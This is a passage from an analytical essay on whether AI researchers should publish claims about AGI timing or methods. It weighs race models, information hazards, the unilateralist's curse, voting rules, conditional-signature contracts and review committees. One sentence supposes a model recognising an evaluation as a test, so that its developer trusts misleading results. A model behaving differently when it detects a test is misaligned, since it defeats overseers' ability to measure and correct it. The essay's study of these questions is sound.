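In this model the highest score always wins, but real research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to a race between two states. If their scores are k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability

exp(m·k₁) / (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)).

The number m measures how decisive the race is. A state with a lead of 0.2 wins 60% of the time if m is 2, 77% if m is 6, and 98% if m is 20.

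Emery-Xu and colleagues also found that states are safest when they know nothing, but their result on knowledge of rivals was different. With µ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, making both states' capabilities public is riskier than keeping them private only when m, the decisiveness of the race, is above about 6. In a less decisive race, the leader loses little by being careful, and a state that can see it is far behind has less reason to cut corners. Even in a very decisive race, openness can add little risk. As m grows without limit, the model becomes that of Armstrong and colleagues, whose formulas give a risk of about 49% at these values whether capabilities are public or private.

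In the 1950s the Soviet Union boasted about its long-range missiles but didn't show that it had many. The United States believed it was far behind and built rapidly. By 1961 it had 40 such missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible proof of Soviet capabilities might have prevented that race. Sputnik, by contrast, was a public demonstration by a rival who was only slightly ahead, and it led the United States to speed up its own satellite programme. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and did not set off a race with its rivals. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases don't test it.

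The missile example should worry anyone who makes claims about when AGI will arrive. Like Soviet boasts about missiles, a laboratory's announcement that AGI is two years away can frighten rivals without showing them how far ahead the laboratory is. Including checkable evidence may make the claim safer if the laboratory's lead is large, but more dangerous if it is small.

Predicted dates for AGI may also change how decisive people think the race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues reason that states expecting rapid progress will tend to believe that small leads matter, and so will cut more corners on safety. They also suggest, without modelling it, that a state might cut corners merely because it thinks its rival believes small leads matter. They therefore warn that unfounded hype about rapid progress could needlessly increase the risk.

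Their example of such hype was the talk of imminent human-level AI that followed progress in language models, when surveyed experts thought it was decades away. Expert estimates have since become much shorter. A rule against hype would have silenced some careless people in 2023, and might also have silenced some who were right early.

Rivals may also need information about one another to slow down together. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, reports on a game-theory analysis by researchers at MIT and Columbia in which a successful slowdown among AI companies depends on trust and transparency. Armstrong and colleagues similarly conceded that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. Both points weaken the case for hiding a laboratory's progress, though neither is a reason to publish a method.

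### Waiting keeps the choice open

A researcher who stays silent this year can still publish next year, but once she publishes, she can't make people forget what they have read. This asymmetry can justify waiting even when she thinks publishing would probably do good.

Suppose a researcher sees a 60% chance that publishing would do 10 units of good and a 40% chance that it would do 12 units of harm. Publishing now has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2, so it seems worthwhile. But if she will know within a year whether publishing would do good or harm, she can wait and publish only if it would do good. Waiting has an expected value of 6 before any loss from the delay, so she should wait unless the delay destroys more than 80% of the benefit.

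She will probably learn less than that. If the coming year's evidence points the right way 75% of the time, waiting is worth 3.3 before subtracting the losses from delay, and it stops being the better choice once delay destroys about 47% of the benefit. If she would learn nothing, she should publish now, because waiting would only reduce the benefit. "Wait until we know more" is therefore a good reason to delay only if she can say what she expects to find out or whom she will ask.

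The effects of waiting can be irreversible too. Suppose AGI is three years away and governments need two years to write and enforce safety rules. If a researcher waits eighteen months to warn them, the rules will come six months too late, and she can't get that time back any more than she could take back a published paper. Waiting does the most harm when AGI is near, so someone confident of a short timeline has less reason to wait than someone who isn't.

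The reversibility argument supports silence about methods better than silence about dates. A researcher can tell a few safety researchers about a method in private and get much of the benefit, although each of them might leak it. A private warning about timing does much less, since laws usually need public support. She can also publish her probabilities for when AGI will arrive and say how much they depend on technical reasons she won't share.

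The argument also assumes that nobody else with the same result publishes it while she waits.

### What the case needs to be true

Restraint makes sense only if the claim would tell developers something they didn't know, they would act on it, and the speed-up would do more harm than the warning would do good. Suppose a speed-up would do 100 units of harm, and there is a 50% chance that developers would act on the claim if it were new to them. If the chance that it is new is 5%, the expected harm is 2.5, and a warning worth 5 units justifies speaking. If the chance is 40%, the expected harm is 20, and the same warning doesn't come close. (Leake would reply that developers can know about an idea and still not give it enough attention, so "new" has to include ideas they have neglected.)

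Anyone weighing a disclosure has to consider its effects on developers and governments separately. A forecast of AGI within three years may be familiar to every large laboratory but still surprise legislators. In that case, it does little harm and might do some good. A technical argument for a neglected training method is likely to have the opposite effect, since developers can use it immediately and most legislators can't evaluate it.

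The benefit of a warning is the hardest part to estimate, because it depends on whether the people who become cautious can restrain the people who don't. Leake thinks they mostly can't, so one ambitious builder outweighs many frightened ones. If governments that took a warning seriously could inspect laboratories and halt dangerous projects, the warning might be worth giving even if it also encouraged a few more people to build.

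## The case for speaking openly

Governments can restrain a reckless developer only if they believe that AGI is near and know enough about it to write rules that work. Most of the people who could inform them work in or around the AI industry. Advocates of openness want those people to say what they know, and think that those who favor withholding such knowledge overestimate how much one person's silence achieves.

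### Reasons that nobody can check

An organisation may announce that AGI is near and add that its reasons are too dangerous to publish. The announcement could be true, but an organisation that raises money to build AGI, or to protect people from it, benefits when donors expect AGI soon. It could make the same announcement with poor reasons or none.

Suppose outsiders think there is a 20% chance that an organization has strong evidence that AGI is near. The organization would announce an early date for AGI 90% of the time if its evidence were strong, and 60% of the time if it were weak. By Bayes' rule, the announcement should raise the outsiders' estimate from 20% to only 27%. If independent reviewers then examine the evidence, and they approve strong evidence 90% of the time and weak evidence 10% of the time, their approval should raise the estimate to 77%.

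The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies how to make AGI safe, decided in 2018 to keep most of its results internal by default. It feared that even talking to other safety researchers about its work would spread a way of thinking that would reach OpenAI and speed it up. *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines* (2023), an essay against this kind of caution, quotes a MIRI insider who concluded that they hadn't had enough evidence for this fear and "should have shared more". Few outsiders could have told them so. One commenter on the essay, who also withholds some ideas, couldn't say whether MIRI was too careful without knowing its secrets.

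Secrecy can also keep arguments that AGI is far away out of the debate. Someone who doubts that AGI is near may have a list of abilities that AI lacks and that nobody is making progress on. If the list is clear enough to convince people, developers can use it as a research plan, so the doubter also has a reason to keep quiet. If AGI is in fact far away, that silence can do harm. People who expect AGI within a few years may stop saving money, safety researchers may abandon work that needs a decade, and the public may stop listening when the predicted date passes.

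Supporters of restraint can answer that secrecy is not a sign of dishonesty, because we'd expect it if the reasons really were dangerous. An organisation can show its evidence to a few outsiders, and a doubter can point out mistakes in other people's forecasts without listing what AI lacks. But the outsiders have to be independent. If they are friends of the organisation and approve weak evidence 60% of the time, their approval raises the 27% to only 36%.

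### Who learns something new

People who work with AI models every day already have a good idea of what the models can do, but most legislators and many scientists in other fields don't. Published test results should therefore teach outsiders more than developers. The largest developers are also already moving about as fast as their money, chips and staff allow, so even a very impressive result can't speed them up much.

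Ignorance of what a model can do is dangerous even when its developer means well. A company that underrates its model may not protect it from theft. If the company assumes that the model can't tell a test from real use, it may trust the results of a test that the model recognized as a test. Safety researchers can also fall behind if they agree not to discuss a coming development that developers continue to discuss. In 2023, people began turning language models into agents that pursue a goal by themselves. A few safety researchers had expected this, but it surprised many others.

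A later slowdown may also offset part of any speed-up. If a report leads investors to spend money this year that they would have spent next year, developers use up the easiest improvements sooner, and further progress becomes harder. Suppose publishing test results speeds up AI by ten days this year and slows it by five days just before AGI. AGI then arrives five days earlier overall. But if safety researchers learn more in one day with nearly finished AGI than in two days with today's models, they still learn more in total. Nobody has measured how large the later slowdown would be, and new investors might keep speeding up AI for years.

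The argument for openness is especially strong when a company is about to build AGI. If it trains the system in secret, a handful of people will make decisions that affect everyone, and outside experts can't warn them about a mistake. Secrecy also may not stop the most important rivals from learning about the work. The Manhattan Project hid the atomic bomb from most of Congress but not from Soviet spies. A company could instead publish its internal measurements of progress, let thousands of outside researchers study its unreleased models under supervision, and allow its employees to describe how it uses those models.

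Those measures would reveal to competitors much about which methods work and help them raise money. Smaller companies probably don't have spies as good as the Soviet Union's. If only the careful companies are open, information flows from them to the careless ones. A law requiring every company to disclose the same things would avoid that one-way flow, although it might still speed up the industry.

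### Can anyone use the warning?

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines when publishing AI research helps people who would misuse it more than people who would defend against misuse. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news. Computer security researchers usually publish the software flaws they find, on the grounds that attackers will find them anyway and publication helps defenders fix them. OpenAI's critics applied the same argument to GPT-2. Two master's students at Brown University built and released their own version of the model to show that withholding it was futile.

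Shevlane and Dafoe replied that software flaws are unusually easy to fix. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, and many computers install it automatically. Other weaknesses can't be fixed this way. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete defence was to give up master keys. Criminals have used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice over the phone, and people can't easily stop relying on voices to recognise one another. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases.

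Their framework mainly covers deliberate misuse, but in an appendix they suggest extending it to careless use. That extension suits claims about AGI timing, where the "attackers" are developers who would cut safety work to finish sooner and the main defence is a law or treaty.

According to Shevlane and Dafoe, publication most helps those who can use the knowledge but couldn't have discovered it themselves. For a timing claim, this group probably includes legislators, but also any rich state or investor that has no AI laboratory yet and could pay for one. Whether the claim does more good than harm depends largely on whether the legislators react more strongly than these states and investors.

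The case for speaking openly also depends on whether the defence can be ready in time. If AGI is three years away and a good law takes two years to pass and enforce, a warning that makes legislators start today gets the law ready in time, as long as the warning doesn't bring AGI forward by more than a year. But if legislators ignore the warning, even a one-month speed-up is a loss.

A law is much slower than a software patch, and a law in one country doesn't bind the others. But unlike most defences against AI misuse, a law doesn't require millions of people to change their habits. Only a few companies and states own data centres large enough to train the most powerful models, so inspectors could cover most of the danger by visiting relatively few places. This advantage will shrink if training becomes cheap.

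Direction claims give developers more help, but they can also help defenders. Safety researchers who learn which method will lead to AGI can study that method and perhaps make it safer. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that the design of a centrifuge for enriching uranium, however, doesn't help anyone build a better bunker. Where the danger is an accident, developers can sometimes fix the technology itself. They need time to do this, which is a reason to tell safety researchers before everyone else.

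Shevlane and Dafoe set out to measure only how openness affects security, so they left out its other benefits, such as economic growth and civilian control of science. They did warn that laboratories become harder to hold to account when they publish less.

### How much safety ideas help developers

Developers may get little from most safety research. Researchers in every field tend to believe strongly in their own approach and seldom drop it because somebody recommends another. When a field gets stuck, people often know what the obstacle is but not how to get past it, so they learn nothing when someone names it. It is also hard to make AI much more powerful by accident, because so many people are already trying to do it.

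A language model often answers better if it first writes out its reasoning. Several people discovered this independently within about two months of the release of the language model GPT-3 in 2020, but the technique did not spread widely at the time. Few people had access to the model, and the technique didn't yet work very well. If those were the reasons, publicizing it more in 2020 would have changed little. Leake could reply that the idea was public but neglected, and that attention makes such ideas dangerous.

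Caution also has drawbacks. *I Would Have Solved Alignment* argues that nobody can work out how to build a safe general intelligence without learning something about how to build a general intelligence. Researchers who avoid every topic that might help developers will therefore avoid the most promising safety topics. They will also get less criticism from one another, and developers won't use safety techniques they have never seen. The essay adds that the public takes warnings about AI more seriously when leading AI researchers sign them, and few people become leading researchers without publishing.

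The average idea may be harmless, but a rare exception could matter more than all the others. For example, 100 safety ideas might each speed up safety research by three days, while only one of them also speeds up developers, by 180 days. Publishing them all would gain 300 days for safety research and 180 for developers. If a reviewer held back the ten most worrying ideas, with an 80% chance that the dangerous one was among them, safety research would still gain 270 days, and developers would gain only 36 on average.

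Reviewing ideas one at a time thus looks better than publishing everything or publishing nothing, if reviewers can recognise a dangerous idea reasonably often. The commenter who couldn't judge MIRI reviews their own work this way. They find it stressful and never know whether they have decided correctly, but still prefer it to a blanket policy.

### If somebody else will say it anyway

The same essay distinguishes government bans and agreements among companies from "individual withdrawal", in which one worried person holds back alone. Individual withdrawal can't stop AI, because many others see no danger and will carry on. We can use the unilateralist's curse model to estimate how much one person achieves by withholding a single insight.

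In the earlier case of twenty people with independent errors and V\* = −1, each person stays silent with probability 0.841. Even though disclosure is harmful and the researcher is right to think so, her silence prevents it only if the other nineteen also stay silent, which has probability 0.841^19, or about 4%.

The result changes a good deal with the number of other people and the amount of harm. These are the chances that one person's silence prevents the disclosure:

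| Other people able to disclose | V\* = −1 | V\* = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 98% |
| 4 | 50% | 91% |
| 9 | 21% | 81% |
| 19 | 4% | 65% |

Holding back alone works well when few others have the insight, or when the harm is so large that nearly everyone can see it, but it works badly where the unilateralist's curse is strongest.

A rule that everyone follows does much better. Let the disclosure do 100 units of harm, and let silence cost each person 10 units because colleagues can't comment on her work. If the researcher would otherwise speak, holding back costs her 10 units and prevents less than 4 units of expected harm. A rule that kept all twenty people silent would prevent about 97 units. Most of them would have stayed silent anyway, so it would impose a new cost on only about three people, or 32 units in total. The curse is thus a good reason for the twenty to agree on a rule, and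 a much weaker reason for one of them to hold back if there is no rule. (Bostrom and colleagues themselves proposed a shared principle.)

Shevlane and Dafoe think a researcher should ask what decision she would want the whole field to make, rather than excuse publication by saying somebody else will publish soon. If every researcher made that excuse, they would all publish, including those who wished nobody would. But if nobody else asks what the whole field should do, a researcher who holds back for that reason gives up publishing without getting most of the benefit of everyone holding back.

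Even so, the 4% figure may understate the value of her silence, because silence can delay a disclosure that it doesn't prevent. If each of the other nineteen who favours disclosure speaks at a random time in the next two years, her silence delays it by about seven months on average (counting the delay as two years if nobody speaks). That could be valuable if a law is nearly ready. The commenter with the case-by-case approach also uses the excuse to justify silence, reasoning that if developers are bound to discover an idea on the way to AGI, the commenter can keep quiet until they publish it and then discuss it freely.

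Her silence is also worth more if she is better known than her colleagues, because her example might influence them, provided they know she is holding back. If her example halves each colleague's chance of speaking, from about 16% to 8%, the chance that all nineteen stay silent rises from 4% to 21%.

The 4% also depends on errors being independent. If everyone's errors have a correlation of 0.5 and the researcher has judged disclosure harmful, the others have probably made similar judgements, and they all stay silent 41% of the time. If she favours disclosure and holds back only out of deference, her silence prevents the disclosure only 5% of the time, because whatever misled her has probably misled at least one of the others.

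### What people learn from silence

Keeping quiet about an idea can reveal that it is valuable. Bostrom warned that clumsy attempts to suppress discussion often backfire, because an adversary who notices one may infer the idea's value and put more effort into exploring it. His example is *Spycatcher*, a memoir by the former British intelligence officer Peter Wright. Bostrom calls it "rather dull", but it became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. A Soviet physicist made a similar inference during the Second World War, when American papers on nuclear fission stopped appearing.

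Suppose a laboratory studies twenty methods and finds that one works. It usually publishes on 80% of its methods each year, but this year it publishes nothing on the one that works. A rival who knows what the laboratory studies will find about five methods missing from its papers, four of them for ordinary reasons. The rival now has five candidates to test instead of twenty, although the laboratory has disclosed nothing. Openly asking other researchers to stop discussing the method would be worse, since it would leave only one candidate.

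The laboratory could hide the discovery better if it always kept most of its work private. If it usually published on only 10% of its methods, about eighteen methods would be missing from its publications, and the rival would learn almost nothing from their absence. MIRI's policy of keeping most results internal has this advantage, though it also withholds many harmless results from people who could use them. A laboratory has to adopt such a policy well before it has anything to hide, because a sudden change would also be a signal.

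Famous failures also make suppression look less effective than it is. People hear about banned books that became bestsellers, but not about ideas that researchers left out of their papers. Bostrom warned about clumsy suppression, whereas a researcher who decides not to write an essay leaves no trace for a rival to notice.

A forecaster who stops publishing dates usually reveals less than a researcher who announces that AGI is near but refuses to explain why. The forecaster may have lost interest or changed jobs, but rivals learn from the researcher's refusal that a well-placed person has found something worth hiding. Legislators, meanwhile, can't check her claim. She could argue more safely from evidence that is already public, but then she could only defend a date that the public evidence supports.

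## Rules for deferring to others, and how well each works

Several people who hold the same dangerous insight will usually do better with a shared rule than with separate decisions. Bostrom and colleagues proposed a general one, the principle of conformity. Under this principle, people who want the common good and could each act alone should do so less often, by just enough to cancel the unilateralist's curse. It doesn't rule out acting alone. A researcher who is the only one with an insight needn't change her behaviour at all, and two people need to hold back less than twenty. (The principle also covers people who could each block something good.)

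Suppose the researcher has evidence that a neglected training method will lead to AGI, and four people at other laboratories have the same evidence. She leans towards publishing. She could follow the principle in three ways:

- She could share her reasoning. She would show the other four her results, explain why she thinks publication would help, listen to their objections, and hope that all five end up with the same view.
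- She could correct her own estimate. Without talking to anyone, she would lower her opinion of publication to allow for the chance that she is simply the most optimistic of the five.
- She could let others decide. She would go along with a vote or an institution even if she still thought it was wrong. Bostrom and colleagues' slogan for this is "comply in action, defy in thought".

Sharing the reasoning is the natural first step, but people may still disagree after sharing everything. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that perfectly rational people can't disagree if they began with the same beliefs and their current beliefs are common knowledge among them, but researchers don't begin with the same beliefs. One may be convinced that laboratories ignore outside advice and another that they copy everything, and looking at the same test results won't settle that disagreement.

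### Correcting one's own estimate

A company at an oil auction can avoid the winner's curse by bidding what the field would be worth if every other company's estimate were lower than its own. Economists call this bid shading.

The researcher can do the same by assuming that she is pivotal and judging publication as if the other four had all considered it and declined. She might write down how much good she expects publication to do, then imagine each of the four turning it down and ask what that person could have noticed that she missed. If publication still looks good, she publishes.

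Bostrom and colleagues calculate how large the correction should be in a simple case. They assume that the true value of a disclosure and the error in each person's estimate both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The errors are independent, everyone knows these facts, and everyone publishes only if their estimate is above the same threshold. The best threshold is 0 for one person, 0.54 for two people and 1 for four.

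In this model, half of any estimate is error on average, so a person with an estimate of 1 would ordinarily expect publication to be worth 0.5. If she is in a group of four and assumes that the other three have decided against publishing, she should expect it to be worth 0.

The correction prevents most harmful disclosures while blocking a smaller share of beneficial ones. If four people act on their uncorrected estimates, a disclosure with a true value of −1 gets out 50% of the time. If each person discloses only when their estimate exceeds 1, it gets out 9% of the time, while a disclosure worth +1 still gets out 94% of the time. This threshold blocks mildly good disclosures more often, and one worth +0.5 gets out 77% of the time instead of 99%.

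She can also use this method without knowing who the others are, as long as she can guess how many there are. A rough guess is often enough, because the threshold rises more slowly as the group grows. Going from one person to two raises it by 0.54, but going from four to five raises it by only about 0.13.

However, these thresholds are right only if everyone uses them. Suppose the other three people in the group of four have never heard of the curse and publish whenever their own estimates are positive. Their silence means that all three estimates were negative, which is much stronger evidence against publishing than three estimates below 1, so she should publish only if her own estimate is above about 2.5. Most real colleagues haven't agreed on a threshold, so the published figures are probably too low for someone who adopts them alone.

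Bostrom and colleagues doubt that many people could apply the full method. The value of a disclosure is rarely a single number that people can compare, and few people can do the calculation in their heads.

### What happens when everybody makes the correction

Sami Petersen's essay *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* uses game theory to work out what happens if everyone makes this correction. The mathematics comes from a 1998 paper by Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer on juries that must reach a unanimous verdict. Such a jury is much like a group that stays silent only if all its members do.

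The earlier example can be extended from five researchers to fifteen, each with a private signal that is right 75% of the time. The claim is again equally likely to be good or harmful, and releasing a harmful claim is exactly as bad as suppressing a good one.

If fifteen people each get an independent signal that is right 75% of the time, and each speaks whenever their own signal is favourable, a harmful claim stays secret only if all fifteen signals are right. The probability of that is 0.75^15, or 1.3%, so the claim gets out 98.7% of the time.

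This can't be an equilibrium, meaning a situation in which nobody would gain by changing their behaviour. A pivotal researcher would have to weigh her one favourable signal against fourteen unfavourable ones. The chance that the claim is good would then be about 1 in 1.6 million, so she should keep quiet. But silence from everybody isn't an equilibrium either. If the others stay silent whatever they think, their silence isn't evidence against the claim, and she is again 75% confident.

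The symmetric solution lies in between. People with unfavourable signals stay silent, and each person with a favourable signal speaks with some probability s. For anyone to be willing to leave this to chance, speaking and staying silent must look equally good, so a pivotal person with a favourable signal must think the claim equally likely to be good or harmful. If the claim is good, each of the others speaks with probability 0.75s, and if it is harmful, with probability 0.25s. The condition is therefore

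0.75 × (1 − 0.75s)^14 = 0.25 × (1 − 0.25s)^14.

Dividing and taking the fourteenth root gives (1 − 0.25s)/(1 − 0.75s) = 3^(1/14) ≈ 1.0816, so s ≈ 0.145. Each person who thinks the claim is good should therefore speak about one time in seven.

The group's error rates follow from this:

- A harmful claim gets out with probability 1 − (1 − 0.25s)^15, or about 43%.
- A good claim stays secret with probability (1 − 0.75s)^15, or about 18%.

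The correction therefore more than halves the risk of releasing a harmful claim, but the group is still wrong about 30% of the time overall, compared with 25% for one researcher alone. The group does so badly because each person has to account for fourteen other people's possible doubts by deciding at random whether to speak. Bostrom and colleagues' thresholds work better because the estimates in their model vary in strength, so the people who speak are those with the most favourable evidence.

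Adding more people barely changes the equilibrium. With a very large group, a harmful claim is released about 42% of the time and a good one stays secret about 19% of the time. If people just followed their signals, they would almost certainly release the harmful claim. More accurate signals help more than extra people do, and the two error rates fall to 24% and 7% if the fifteen signals are right 90% of the time.

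The results also depend on how bad the two errors are relative to each other. If releasing a harmful claim is one and a half times as bad as suppressing a good one, the harmful claim gets out 30% of the time, but the good one stays secret 33% of the time. If releasing a harmful claim is three times as bad, nobody ever speaks. Cautious AI safety researchers may see a potential route to AGI in close to this way, in which case fifteen of them could all keep quiet about something that most of them privately think the world should know.

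It's unclear whether real people reason this way. The essay cites an experiment by Guarnaschelli and colleagues (2000) in which individual jurors responded to the odd incentives of a unanimity rule, although the theory predicted the juries' verdicts less well. Someone who has just found a possible route to AGI is unlikely to decide whether to mention it by picking a number at random.

### Letting someone else decide

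People can avoid the calculation by adopting a deference norm, a rule that leaves the decision whether to disclose to a group, a vote, an institution or another person. In Bostrom and colleagues' simplest example, the tallest person able to disclose decides for everyone. Height has nothing to do with good judgement, but the rule lifts the curse because the outcome depends on the tallest person's estimate instead of the most optimistic one. For the fifteen researchers, it lowers the error rate from 30% to 25%. However, nobody corrects the tallest person's mistakes, and Bostrom and colleagues think hardly anyone would accept such a rule.

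People are more likely to accept an institution that already exists, such as a law, a professional custom or an employer's publication review. After two studies in the early 2000s that some people thought could help make biological weapons, a group of scientific journals voluntarily agreed to screen papers for material that was easy to misuse. If no suitable institution exists, people can create one, as American microbiologists did in 1974 when they suspended research on recombinant DNA until they could agree on safety guidelines.

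An institution helps less if it covers only some of the people who could disclose. Bostrom and colleagues warn that national laws can move the curse up to the level of countries, because the country most in favour of an initiative will allow it. The same is true of AI laboratories. Suppose fifteen people, three at each of five laboratories, could make a disclosure with V\* = −1. If they act alone, the chance that at least one discloses is 93%. If each laboratory takes its own majority vote, the chance that at least one approves the disclosure is about 30%. If all fifteen take a single majority vote, the chance of approval is about 1 in 1,100.

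To follow the voting norm, the researcher would press for a majority vote among everyone able to disclose, abide by the result, and encourage the others to do the same. A vote is hard for one badly mistaken person to swing, since it depends on the middle estimate. It also makes honesty easy. In the example of the fifteen researchers, a voter is pivotal when seven of the others have voted for release and seven against. Their signals cancel out, so the voter can follow her own. The vote goes wrong only when at least eight signals are wrong, which happens about 1.7% of the time. (If the researchers tend to make the same mistakes, it will go wrong more often than that.)

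Bostrom and colleagues use charts to compare several of these rules for five people. The table below shows how the rules perform under their assumptions. The last column gives each rule's average payoff as a share of what people who knew the true value would achieve.

| Rule | Disclosure worth −1 gets out | Disclosure worth +1 gets out | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person acts on their own estimate | 58% | over 99% | 53% |
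| One arbitrary person decides | 16% | 84% | 71% |
| Everyone uses the best threshold | 8% | 95% | 83% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% | 88% |
| Everyone pools their estimates | 1% | 99% | 91% |

Even the arbitrary rule recovers a good part of the value lost to the curse. Bostrom and colleagues say it nearly matches the threshold method, which seems overstated given a gap of 12 percentage points. Voting provides almost all the benefit of pooling estimates, although each voter reveals only which side she favors.

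When people can't hold a vote, they can adopt the norm that a researcher discloses only if she thinks a majority of those able to disclose would vote for it. If everyone predicts the others' views accurately, the result is the same as in a real vote. Bostrom and colleagues expect some benefit even from poor predictions, provided the most optimistic people realise they are optimists.

That condition is hard to meet. Suppose one of the fifteen has a favourable signal and doesn't know what the others think. She is 75% confident that the claim is good, and if it is good, most of the others probably have favourable signals too. She should therefore be about 75% confident that a majority would support her. Everyone with a favourable signal will reason the same way and speak, so a harmful claim will get out 98.7% of the time, the same rate as if nobody had imagined a vote.

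An imagined vote works only when a researcher has real evidence about her colleagues. For example, she may know from years of conversation that most of them worry more than she does about helping developers, or that they have had the same result for a year without publishing it. A researcher who is new to the problem and assumes that sensible people will agree with her gets no protection from imagining a vote.

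### Asking for advice without giving the idea away

The rules that work best require people to talk to one another, which can do harm when the subject is a secret. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that sharing information may itself be the act in dispute. For example, if a researcher explains a route to AGI to twenty people to ask whether she should reveal it, she has already revealed it to them.

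A researcher is safe enough discussing a method with people who already know it, such as her co-authors and manager, because she reveals it to nobody new. The difficulty arises when she doesn't know who else knows it, or when nobody else does.

Suppose only one researcher has the insight, and disclosure has a value of −1. If she decides by herself, she has a 16% chance of wrongly disclosing it. If she asks four colleagues for advice and each of the five then acts on their own estimate, the chance that at least one of them discloses it rises to 58%, because consulting them has created the unilateralist's curse. If all five agree to follow a majority vote and keep to the agreement, the chance of disclosure falls to 3%.

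More realistically, the colleagues might leak the insight. If each of the four has a 2% chance of leaking it whatever the vote, the total risk is about 11%, which is still lower than if she decides alone. Above roughly 3.5% per person, she is safer not asking. If she consults two people instead of four, a 2% chance of leaking gives a total risk of about 10%, and asking is worthwhile until each person's chance reaches 5%. In this example, she therefore gains nothing by consulting more than two people, and consulting only two requires less trust in each.

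A researcher could also ask for advice by describing the type of claim without revealing its content. For example, she might ask a colleague, "Would you publish an argument that a known training method leads to AGI, if a large laboratory could test it within a month?" The colleague can answer by thinking about how laboratories and governments tend to react, without learning which method she has in mind.

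An adviser given only a general description of a method can't check whether the evidence for it is good or whether laboratories already know about it. If the method is more dangerous than most of its type, every adviser will underrate the danger in the same way, so asking ten of them won't fix the mistake. More detail would help the advisers, but it would also make the method easier for a laboratory to find. A laboratory choosing among 200 methods may have only a handful left to consider after learning that the right one is two years old and cheap to test.

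Even a vague question can reveal something. When a researcher who has never worried about publication asks about a hypothetical route to AGI, her colleagues will guess that it isn't hypothetical. She could hide the real case among several invented ones, or she and her colleagues could agree on how to treat each type of claim before any of them has a secret. They might decide that anyone may publish a forecast based on public evidence but must first show an unpublished method to two named people. This agreement would be crude, but they could make it without revealing anything.

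A researcher deciding whether to publish a claim about when AGI will arrive can often ask colleagues for advice without revealing her evidence. For example, she can ask whether to predict publicly that AGI will arrive within three years, and not tell them about the experiment that convinced her. The prediction is much less useful to a developer than the experimental method. Her colleagues' advice will be worse because they haven't seen the evidence, but they can still tell her how the public and other laboratories are likely to respond.

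### Signatures that stay private until enough people sign

Some people who expect AGI soon may keep quiet because they fear for their jobs. They might sign a public warning with a hundred colleagues but not with three. In *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device*, Cashman (2026) proposes a way for such people to speak together, which he calls a Social Assurance Contract.

An organiser fixes an exact statement, a list of people who may sign it, and the number of signatures needed. An administrator checks the signatures and keeps them private until that number is reached, then publishes all the names together. If too few people sign, the administrator publishes none. Employees of AI laboratories could use this kind of contract for a statement that AGI is likely within three years and that governments should prepare for it.

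In Cashman's model, an employer can retaliate less against each signer when more people sign, so people would rather not appear on a short list. The contract protects them from that risk, so it can draw in people who would not speak openly. The effect can be small. In one example, conditions range from 0 (least favourable to speaking out) to 1 (most favourable), and people sign the contract above 0.618 but speak openly only above 0.643.

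The contract needs a core of committed supporters, such as well-known or retired scientists, whose support makes the target look reachable. The number of names required must be high enough to protect the signers but not so high that nobody expects to reach it. If employers can punish a hundred people as easily as three, the contract does not protect the signers.

Signers also need to trust the administrator. With the figures from another of Cashman's examples, the contract loses its advantage over speaking openly once people see more than about a 4% chance that the administrator will leak their names to the people they fear. He suggests dividing the decryption key among several trustees so that none of them can read the list alone. Signers may back out after publication. If 100 names are enough for safety and up to 20 might withdraw, the administrator should wait for 120.

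Cashman designed the contract to help people speak, but it could also restrain them. If the fifteen researchers publish their claim only when eight of them have signed, the contract works like a majority vote, with an error rate of 1.7%, as long as nobody publishes the claim without it. Someone who is impatient or very sure can still do so immediately.

The number of names needed to protect signers from retaliation may be far too low to prevent a mistake. Suppose 100 employees are considering a harmful statement with V\* = −1, and each independently has a 16% chance of wrongly favouring it. If ten names are enough to discourage retaliation and the organiser publishes at that point, the statement goes out more than 95% of the time. If the organiser waits for 51 names, it almost never goes out. Cashman leaves open whether the coalition is good for society, so an organiser who worries about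 hazards would have to choose the higher number for reasons outside Cashman's model.

The contract also leaves the consultation problem mostly unsolved, because everyone has to read the exact statement before signing it. This is fine if the statement gives only a date or a general warning, but a statement naming the training method would reveal it to every potential signer, including those who refuse to sign, before any signature is public.

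### A committee that has to justify secrecy

The researcher could instead take her insight to a small committee. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) sets out a procedure for deciding when researchers may withhold dangerous material. The procedure is part of a wider set of rules that otherwise requires them to publish their code, data and methods.

The committee has at least three members: the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study, and an outside expert in the subject. (A company may use its own safety team in place of the expert where the knowledge is proprietary, though important safety claims still need a named outside reviewer.) To restrict anything, the members have to complete and sign a form covering five points:

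- who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale
- how plausible and how large the harm is
- whether they could reduce the harm by removing details or limiting access
- how much they will release, and to whom
- a date or condition for reconsidering the decision

They then publicly record that a restriction exists, what kind of material it covers, who approved it and when they will reconsider it. Anyone can challenge the restriction, and a second committee must then review it. At least half of that committee's members must have taken no part in the original decision.

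The committee can also choose an option between full publication and silence, such as publishing with details removed, sharing the material privately with vetted outsiders, or announcing now and releasing later. The researcher might publish her safety tests, show the training method to two independent teams, and reconsider after a year. She would get advice from people who had seen the evidence, and only a few people would learn the method. The review date also makes it less likely that everyone will forget why the method was withheld and leave it unpublished permanently.

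However, an entry in the public record can tip off rivals, just as a sudden silence can. Adding many routine entries would make the important ones harder to notice, but it would also make it harder for the public to spot the abuses that the record is meant to expose.

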